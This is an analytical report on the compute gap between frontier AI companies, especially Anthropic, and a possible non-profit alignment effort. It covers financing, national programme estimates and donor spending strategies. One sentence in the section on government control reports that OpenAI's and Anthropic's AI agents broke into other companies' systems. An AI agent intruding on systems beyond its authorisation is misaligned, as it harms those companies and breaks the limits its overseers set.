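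Lenders want such guarantees because Anthropic is not yet a safe borrower. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Blackstone expects the company to get a credit rating of BB+, just below investment grade. Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price, getting about $118 in shares for every $100 of debt.

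Suppliers of computing power also invest in the AI companies that buy it. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, AMD $2.5 billion, and four other companies $3.5 billion between them, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Amazon invested earlier, lending Anthropic $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculate that Amazon's claim on Anthropic's shares was worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. Microsoft had similarly backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion by late 2025 and held 27% of the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

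Only a small part of Anthropic's commitments is covered by money its suppliers lend or give it to buy their own products, a practice that worries critics. The suppliers' $26 billion equals about 3% of its commitments, and Google's $10 billion is about 8% of the $121 billion or more that Anthropic owes it for computing capacity. The guarantees are a better reason for concern. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, points out that they may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a very large customer and have to pay the lenders at the same time.

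Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with the company, and Amazon and Google also invest in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic says all three have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, which is one reason it pays other suppliers for more.

A non-profit alignment effort can use very little of this. It can charge for some services, but it has no shares to sell, and lenders would probably want a rich donor to guarantee a large loan. Suppliers do support non-profits. Nvidia promised Ai2 $77 million, but its investment in Anthropic is about 130 times as large, and it can expect that investment to bring a share of future profits and very large chip orders.

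### If revenue disappoints

Anthropic's commitments make sense only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed the October prospectus, concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If it stayed at 47%, revenue over the next four quarters would total about $195 billion, and the $69.8 billion in commitments due in that time would take a little over a third of it. At 15%, revenue would be about $97 billion and the commitments would take 72% of it. With no growth, revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the commitments.

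Anthropic's revenue still seems to be growing. Sacra estimates that it reached an annual rate of $80 billion at the end of October, compared with $68 billion for the third quarter. But price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one or two of them would hurt the company.

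A disappointing year would not reduce Anthropic's compute straight away, because the company would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments whether or not it used the chips. Its easiest large saving would be to end the SpaceXAI contract, worth about $37 billion a year at full delivery. At first it might even have more compute for research, since it could switch idle chips from serving customers to training, although it could also rent them out to raise cash. The larger effect would come a few years later, when Anthropic ordered less new capacity and lenders charged more to finance it.

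Training can also slow down for reasons unrelated to money. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay reduces the compute used in a company's largest run, but the company must still pay for the chips.

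## What a national programme could finance

A national programme is an AI development project that a government starts and finances, possibly pooling private companies' compute. A government can pay for compute without customers or investors, and it can order companies to hand over compute they have. No government is known to have started a programme that rivals the largest companies, so estimates of how large one could be are based on older national projects.

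In the most detailed of these estimates, from July 2025, Berg and Ho work out how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if it gave AI the priority it once gave the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They assume ample money and political support, and neither recommend nor predict such a project.

### An Apollo-sized budget

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. In 2025, the same share was about $122 billion a year. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA received about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure and assume that the government spends that amount every year for three years.

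| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money over three years | $244 billion a year | $732 billion |
| Money for hardware | 80% of the total | $586 billion |
| Computing speed | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in the first year, improving by 30% a year | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 17 million H100-equivalents |
| 100-day run with 16-bit numbers | 40% utilisation | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same run with 8-bit numbers | Twice the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

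The multiplication is correct and gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute, but Berg and Ho describe it as about 10,000 times. The larger ratio fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which comes from a separate calculation. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would pay for about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, half the result of the multiplication.

Hardware provides less computing power per dollar than the estimate assumes. A server with eight B300 chips, priced at $1 million, provides about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, while Berg and Ho's trend implies 2.9 × 10¹⁰ for 2026. If prices stayed at the 2026 level for all three years, the run would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A government might get a bulk discount, but ordering almost $200 billion of hardware a year could also push prices up, as Berg and Ho acknowledge.

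The date has slipped too. To finish by the end of 2027, the government had to start buying in 2025. If it began in January 2027, it would make the third year's purchases in 2029.

### Pooling the country's chips

Berg and Ho's other calculation is based on the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Using Nvidia's revenue and the US share of world AI compute, they estimate that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation in mid-2025. They project that companies will add about $230 billion of hardware a year on average, which would bring the total stock to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

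Applying the prices from the first calculation to these sums gives 22 to 28 million, depending on whether the first 30% price improvement comes before or after the first year's purchases. So 27 million is reasonable, if a little high. But the estimate leaves out Google's TPUs, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

As calculated earlier, a 100-day run on all 27 million chips would perform close to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 8-bit numbers. This matches the article's headline figure of 500 times the training compute of Grok 3. The body of the article gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would require 64% utilisation, but Berg and Ho assume 40% elsewhere.

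The more serious problem is that no chips would be left for anything else. For more than three months, American data centres could not use them for chatbots, coding assistants or advertising systems, and the programme could not run experiments. Anthropic's largest run in 2026 may have used about 7% of its compute for the year, according to the rough estimate made earlier from its accounts. If a programme controlled all 27 million chips and used the same share of its annual compute, its largest run would be between 2 and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still over a thousand times the size of GPT-4's.

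Even that jump might be too fast, because a very large run comes after tests at intermediate sizes, and more money can't shorten the time those tests take. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

### How much electricity it would need

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. Their estimate is almost certainly too low.

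At 1,275 watts per chip, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads, 27 million H100s would need about 38 GW. Berg and Ho get to 7.4 GW by multiplying this by the 40% utilisation, which gives 15 GW, and assuming that new chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year. With purchases spread over 2025 to 2027, this improvement would halve the 15 GW.

The efficiency gain is plausible, though faster than the 28% a year that an earlier Epoch AI study found for 2010 to 2024. Multiplying by utilisation is much harder to defend, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power, and the data centre must be able to supply all its chips at their busiest. Without the utilisation step, the estimate is 18.5 GW.

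Real data centres give similar or higher figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reports that Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory, will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and use 200 MW. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 225,000 H100s.

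| Basis for the estimate | Power for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 7.4 GW |
| World total in The Decoder's report | More than 18 GW |
| Berg and Ho without the utilisation factor | 18.5 GW |
| Solstice | 24 GW |
| OpenAI's data centres in 2025 | 30 GW |
| H100s at full power | 38 GW |

A realistic range is therefore about 18 to 30 GW, probably towards the lower end if most of the chips are new.

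Berg and Ho argue that electricity would not limit the project, even at a single site. American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho estimate that enough generating capacity for the project would cost about $8 billion. The government could also invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. If the project needs 18 GW, those gas plants would supply less than half of it. Generating capacity would then cost about $20 billion, still a small part of the project's $732 billion total, but getting turbines and grid connections takes years.

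One enormous site now looks very unlikely by the end of 2027. A pooled programme wouldn't need one, because its chips would already be in data centres with power, but it would need links between those data centres fast enough to train one model across them. The earlier Epoch AI study described this as feasible, and estimated that a single developer could use between 2 and 45 GW across several sites by 2030.

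### The forecast and the 2026 building boom

That study expected training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be possible by 2030 without any national project, limited first by power and then by chip production. For chips, its central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available to train one model, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million is near the bottom of this range, but is for a date about three years earlier.

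Companies have added computing power faster than Berg and Ho projected. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. (It now defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.) *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, or 15 million H100-equivalents. If the stock doubled or tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI's growth figures suggest, the American total reached 30 to 45 million by the end of the year. Some chips are always awaiting installation, so perhaps 18 to 36 million were running. The United States has therefore probably reached 27 million about a year early, without a national project.

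Private spending has also outgrown the historical comparisons. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. When Berg and Ho wrote, an Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what they projected American companies would spend on AI hardware. Such a budget would now be about a quarter of what the industry invests.

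### New money and control of private compute

These changes make the source of a programme's compute more important. Suppose the government spends $244 billion a year on chips when factories are already producing all they can. Most of its chips would be ones that companies would otherwise have bought, so the country's total compute would rise much less than the government's share. Any factories that manufacturers built in response would open too late for a three-year project.

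Taking control of existing compute works immediately and needs far less public money. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, even if the project used no larger a share of its chips for training than a company does. Frontier training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring progress forward by about one year.

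Epoch AI's later figures broadly support these estimates. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. All the compute in the United States, about three-quarters of the world's total, would be five to seven and a half times OpenAI's. If the government pooled only the compute of the five developers with the most (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta), it would have less than half of the world's total, or under five times OpenAI's.

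But the government would mostly be dealing with other companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, and much of it runs cloud services and recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their compute, so a government that wanted it would have to take over their contracts with suppliers and would probably owe compensation. Leaving the companies in place and paying them to work together would be simpler, but their customers would still want the same chips.

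### What the United States finances

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to build a shared research platform from its supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI. Federal officials have compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Its projects include work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of weapons components, and none of them is an attempt to build the world's most capable general model.

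The Genesis Mission's budget is much smaller than the comparison suggests. The total in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) combines contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research grants, datasets and laboratory access. Only part of it is money for compute, and it covers more than one year. The Defense Department, for example, planned over $200 million for the 2026 budget year and over $1.3 billion for 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics. Even if it were all cash for a single year, $5 billion would be about a fiftieth of an Apollo-sized budget.

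Individual grants are small by the standards of AI training. The Energy Department awarded $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, an average of about $13 million each, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. An average grant spent entirely on renting H100s could pay for a training run about the size of Apertus's. Support also comes from a partnership with Japan that began in June 2026, which GovConWire values at $1 billion. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in compute and access to their models.

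Congress has been reluctant to add more. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft allowed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. At the rate OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, $50 billion for the year, it would spend $467.8 million in about three and a half days. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

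The first machine built for Genesis, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026. It has just over 4,000 AMD chips, with a combined 8-bit speed equal to that of about 10,000 H100s, according to the specifications in TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. AMD paid part of the cost and keeps about half of the computing time. If every other Genesis project stopped using the machine, the other half would be enough for a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly smaller than GPT-4's. Lux is the smaller of two supercomputers in a $1 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The larger one, Discovery, is due in 2028.

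Argonne National Laboratory plans larger machines. Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, was due in 2026, and Solstice is to follow, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. The laboratory has meanwhile put TARA, a smaller machine with 2,688 GH200 chips, into service. Solstice would be the first of these government machines that could train a model at recent frontier scale. In 100 days it could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's training took in 2025. But Anthropic has already rented a larger data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as only part of its supply.

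### Other governments

European governments are planning machines of a similar size. The largest public AI machine in the European Union is JUPITER in Germany, which cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 GH200s. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and later said it wanted up to five. Private investors are supposed to supply much of the money. If all five used Blackwell chips, together they would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

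Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to very roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. It has also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will serve all the sciences.

| Machine or plan | Approximate size in H100-equivalents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lux, United States | 10,000, half for Genesis | Opened in 2026 |
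| Equinox, United States | 22,500 | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice, United States | 225,000 | After Equinox |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | Opened in 2025 |
| British expansion | 100,000 | Planned by 2030 |
| JUPITER, European Union | 24,000 | Opened in 2025 |
| One EU gigafactory | 225,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, full size | 900,000 | First fifth planned for 2026 |

The Gulf states have more ambitious plans, although these are mostly commercial. G42, a company with close ties to the UAE government, is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and other partners. Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, announced plans in 2025 to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Both companies depend on American export licences, and in November 2025 the US government allowed each of them chips equivalent to up to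 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or about 80,000 H100s. The Gulf governments only partly control this capacity, because an American AI company may end up using much of it.

China is the one country besides the United States whose government might spend as much on AI as a large American company. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the Chinese government would invest up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, in AI that year. This is close to OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, but the Chinese total covers many projects, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it pays for chips.

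China also has the world's fastest supercomputer by the TOP500 ranking, LineShine in Shenzhen. Its rank is poor evidence of China's ability to train AI models, because the ranking tests 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulations, and LineShine's entry lists no separate AI chips. A better guide is MUFG's estimate that China has 15% of the world's AI compute, about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the government pooled them all for 100 days, they could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, though combining many kinds of chip from different owners would probably lower utilisation a good deal.

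### Whether a full national project will happen

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a national AI programme in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that very capable AI would decide military competition between the United States and China, and that the US government would not leave its development to start-ups with weak security. He expected a few hundred researchers to be working at a secure location by some time between late 2026 and 2028. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation.

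Military importance alone doesn't lead to nationalisation. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, and governments mostly buy these from private industry while keeping a few final steps secret. If AI is similarly a general input, the Pentagon can buy a commercial model and protect the confidential data and software it uses with the model. Nuclear weapons were unusual because the government controlled nearly the whole supply chain and was the only customer.

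Supporters of the Manhattan comparison reply that frontier AI has a bottleneck that electricity never had. A rival can't easily reproduce a training cluster that costs $100 billion, but it can steal the finished model, which is a file, so the government would have strong reasons to guard the model and perhaps the people who know how to make it. This argument depends heavily on training dangerous systems staying extremely expensive, which would give a government time to notice the danger and take control of the few places that could train them. If smaller developers can soon train such systems too, taking over the largest laboratories gains little.

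The government could also gain a great deal of control without a project. It could offer companies help with security in return for a say in their decisions, or threaten them with penalties. Neither would show up as a large item in the federal budget.

At the end of 2026, the US government is some way from taking over AI. In late September, six technology companies agreed with Trump on voluntary standards and independent audits. Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force reports to him and his chief of staff. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that it will review existing law and discuss possible action by Congress, but that its powers over AI development remain unclear. The government's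 website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win, and lists measures including faster permits for data centres and exports of American technology.

This policy helps private companies build faster, and so far it has delivered more compute than Berg and Ho expected from the whole country. It also weakens the financial case for a national project. The Manhattan Project needed public money because nobody could sell atomic bombs at a profit, whereas AI companies have customers and investors. Funding one year at Apollo's share of GDP would require Congress to approve about 200 times the $1.2 billion it refused.

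Security is a better reason to expect more government control. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. A more damaging incident, or evidence that China was about to overtake the United States, could quickly change opinion in Congress. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but he also wants the country to lead. He now cites that aim to justify leaving the companies alone, but he could just as easily use it to justify a takeover. A war over Taiwan would strengthen the case for government control, but it would also cut off many of the chips, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

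On this evidence, a programme with an Apollo-sized budget is unlikely in 2027 or 2028. The government is more likely to take partial control of private compute, for instance by ordering providers to put military work first in an emergency. Such orders could affect a charity well before any national project began, because a provider that had to free chips for the government would probably take them from its smaller customers first.

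## How wide the gap is and how it changes over time

The size of the compute gap depends on which budgets one compares. The table compares three possible compute budgets for an alignment effort with three larger sums. The $12 billion is double what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The $70 billion is the amount of Anthropic's commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the $244 billion is the cost of an Apollo-sized national programme.

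| Alignment effort's compute budget per year | Anthropic's research, $12 billion | Anthropic's commitments, $70 billion | National programme, $244 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 120 | 700 | 2,400 |
| $1 billion | 12 | 70 | 240 |
| $10 billion | 1.2 | 7 | 24 |

These are ratios of dollars, which equal ratios of compute only if both sides pay the same price. If long contracts give Anthropic 50% more FLOP per dollar than a charity gets, the ratio of 120 becomes 180. The $12 billion figure is also low for 2026 as a whole, because Anthropic's spending jumped in the third quarter, and using the full-year estimate of $19 billion would raise the ratio from 120 to 190. The $70 billion figure includes the cost of serving customers. If 66% of it went to research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, the ratio of 700 would fall to about 460. The last column is an upper limit,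 since a programme of that size is unlikely in the next two years.

The $100 million row is the middle case for 2028, in which one organisation has an income of $200 million. This case is ambitious but does not require an extraordinary donor. A $1 billion compute budget would require an income of about $1.5 billion, more than twice the top of the likely range. One Anthropic co-founder could provide that income, because a pledge of about $16 billion would last more than ten years at that rate.

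The budget in the $10 billion row requires a yearly income of at least $12 billion, nearly twice what PierreChuzeville projects for the whole of AI safety in 2028. The seven co-founders' pledges together would fund it for about nine years. The co-founders are unlikely to spend everything on one laboratory, and Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Dario Amodei presented the pledges as a response to inequality. This much money is more plausible for a single large effort than as a yearly income.

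### How fast the gap grows

If a charity had spent $100 million a year on compute throughout 2025 and 2026, Anthropic would have spent 24 times as much in the first half of 2025 and about 120 times as much a year later. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, about a fifth of what it spent in the same period of 2026. Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, so its growth may overstate that of leading AI companies as a whole.

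Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. A charity with a fixed budget can therefore buy 1.49 times as much compute each year while frontier models use five times as much, so it falls behind by a factor of about 3.4 a year. (With the 30% improvement that Berg and Ho assumed, the factor is 3.8.) The gap widens mainly because the companies keep increasing their budgets.

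The effect is very large over three years. In the example below, Anthropic's largest run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough estimate given earlier, and the charity spends its whole $100 million on one run.

| | Late 2026 | Late 2029, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| What $100 million buys | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Largest frontier run | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Compute gap | 20 | About 750 |

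To keep the gap at a factor of 20, the charity would have to raise its yearly compute budget to $3.8 billion by 2029. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that training compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, so the gap would grow by a factor of 19 to 65 over the three years.

But the trend seems unlikely to last that long. At 2029 prices, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $75 billion. If that run took 7% of the company's compute, as Anthropic's largest may have done in 2026, the company would be spending over $1 trillion a year on compute, about as much as the world was investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026.

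### If company spending slows

Chip production is one reason to expect the largest training run to grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the new chips has to double every year. No single run uses more than a small part of the supply, so that share can keep doubling, but not for long.

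Developers have also been making their training runs longer, by about 40% a year. Beyond about nine months, though, a developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

The next table shows how slower growth would affect the charity in the example if chips keep improving by 49% a year.

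| Growth of frontier training compute | Gap widens each year by | Gap in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (current trend) | 3.4 times | 750 |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 2.4 times | 280 |
| 2.5-fold (in line with chip sales) | 1.7 times | 94 |
| 1.49-fold (company spending stays flat) | No change | 20 |

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, the same figure as in the second row. The third row looks the most realistic for the next three years, and even in that case the charity falls almost five times further behind.

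Company budgets could stay flat or fall if customers don't pay enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1–10 billion, and warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. Anthropic has some room to cut back, because about $213.8 billion of its $895 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). But it could also spend more than it has committed so far, because it keeps signing new deals. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

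Companies might also slow down on purpose. Hindustan Times reported that on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. During a pause, the gap between the largest runs would stop growing, but the company would still be adding to its stock of chips.

A slowdown in compute growth would probably also give alignment researchers more time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people need for them. In the model, this length grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projection, systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. The model assumes that AI systems will not rapidly improve AI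 software without more compute. If they did, slower spending on chips would give researchers much less extra time.

### One burst or a steady share

Suppose a donor gives an alignment effort $20 billion, about the value of one co-founder's shares at the offer price. The effort could spend it all in one year, or invest it and fund spending of 5% a year from the returns.

At late-2026 prices, $20 billion would rent about 770,000 H100s for a year. That is half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. With a fifth of that compute, the organisation could do a final training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Anthropic's largest run of 2026. The rest would go to the experiments that such a run needs. For a short time, independent researchers would have a frontier model of their own, with full access to its training data and to copies saved at every stage of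 training.

But few donors could sell that many shares before 2028. By then the same money might buy a run of 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be about 70% of the size of the largest run if the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 18% on the current trend. A year later those figures would fall to 28% and 4%, and the organisation would have no money for another run. Its findings would still be useful if the next generation of models behaved similarly, but it would have to use somebody else's model to study any problems that first appeared in that generation.

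Spending 5% of the endowment a year provides $1 billion annually, as long as the investments earn 5% after inflation. The first year's final run would use about 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the frontier, and later runs would fall further behind. But steady spending buys far more compute in total. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, six years at $1 billion buy as many FLOP as the entire $20 billion would have bought in the first year, without shrinking the endowment. This plan is better for research that needs many experiments at moderate scale, and it lets the organisation keep its staff.

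Buying chips is a compromise between the two. At the cost of ownership worked out earlier, $20 billion would buy about 128,000 B300s and operate them for four years. They could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of Anthropic's largest in 2026, every 100 days. Over the four years, the organisation could do about fourteen runs of that size, but not a much bigger one.

Economic models of AI safety spending differ widely on the best rate. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats all the field's donors as one funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers. The best rate this decade ranges from about 5% of capital a year if AGI is far off to about 35% if it arrives around 2030, with safety hard in both cases. At 35%, the $20 billion would provide $7 billion in the first year and $3 billion in the third. In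 an earlier, simpler model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best rate is only about 3% a year around the expected date of AGI. Neither model accounts for the frontier becoming more expensive to reach every year. Including this would favour faster spending on large runs but matter much less for small experiments.

Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder spends quickly. In their model, being able to spend 20% of the money in the final year raises the chance of success by 56% compared with having no alarm. This is probably too optimistic for compute. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it paid much more for the chips it needed at short notice in 2026. A charity that waited for the alarm would be looking for hundreds of thousands of chips when every AI company wanted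 them too. To be sure of having chips after an alarm, it would have to reserve capacity in advance and pay for it even if no alarm came.

### Saving to buy cheaper chips

A charity could also put off buying compute until chips improve. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, $100 million saved for three years buys 3.3 times as much compute as it would today, even without investment returns. This is a good reason to delay an experiment if its size is fixed and nobody needs the result soon.

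Saving up for a run near the frontier works badly because the gap widens in the meantime. Suppose the charity sets aside $100 million a year for three years and spends the $300 million on one run in late 2029. It gets 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times what one year's money could have bought in 2026. Even if the frontier has grown only 2.5-fold a year, a frontier run is now 31 times as large as the charity's, up from 20 times in 2026. On the current trend, it is about 250 times as large.

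Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are for buying chips, and rental prices can move the other way, as they did in 2026.

Early research may also be more valuable than late research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its compute between customers, more capable models and safety. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety does the most good early, because the knowledge gained reduces the danger at every later stage. The size of the effect depends on the risks Gan assumes, and the model includes a regulator that can order the company to change its plans, which a charity can't do. The reasoning still applies to a charity whose findings AI companies would use. Safety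 knowledge in the model also depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, and a fixed budget is a larger share of the total now than it will be in 2029.

New donors are another reason to spend early. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives the example of a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of its budget this year, but only 1% next year. A compute-heavy project could use the early money to train the engineers it would later need to run a large cluster.

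### Holding AI shares as a hedge

The strongest case for waiting to spend involves shares in AI companies. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their investment. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly speed up further AI research. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that many future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast and each saved dollar will be a smaller part of the total. MacAskill's draft estimate is that a large donor might give away 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30–50%.

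Such returns would keep up with the frontier only if they came quickly enough. A tenfold gain over three years is about 2.2-fold a year. That is faster than the gap would grow if it tracked chip sales (1.7-fold a year), but slower than the current trend (3.4-fold a year). A hundredfold gain over the same period would exceed both rates, but AI companies whose shares rose that fast could raise much more money for chips, and the frontier would probably speed up too.

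AI shares protect an endowment against a widening gap better in a boom than in a crash. Suppose the $20 billion endowment spends 5% a year, or $1 billion, and a company spends $12 billion on research compute, 12 times as much. If AI shares and the company's spending both triple, the ratio rises to 36 for an endowment held in cash but stays at 12 for one held in AI shares. If the shares lose three-quarters of their value and the company halves its spending, the ratio falls to 6 for the endowment in cash but rises to 24 for the one in shares. The company's spending falls less than its share price because it has signed contracts for years ahead.

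A donor who mainly fears very fast progress should accept this trade, since a crash would probably leave more time for research. But shares in one company are a poor way to make it. Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a personal scandal shortly before Anthropic's listing, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* describes a company shaken for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. Shares in a mix of AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies would track the cost of frontier compute more closely.

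## Whether better algorithms could make up the difference

A smaller developer can gain effective compute without buying more chips if it finds better methods, such as a better model design, a better way to train the model, or better training data.

### How fast methods improve

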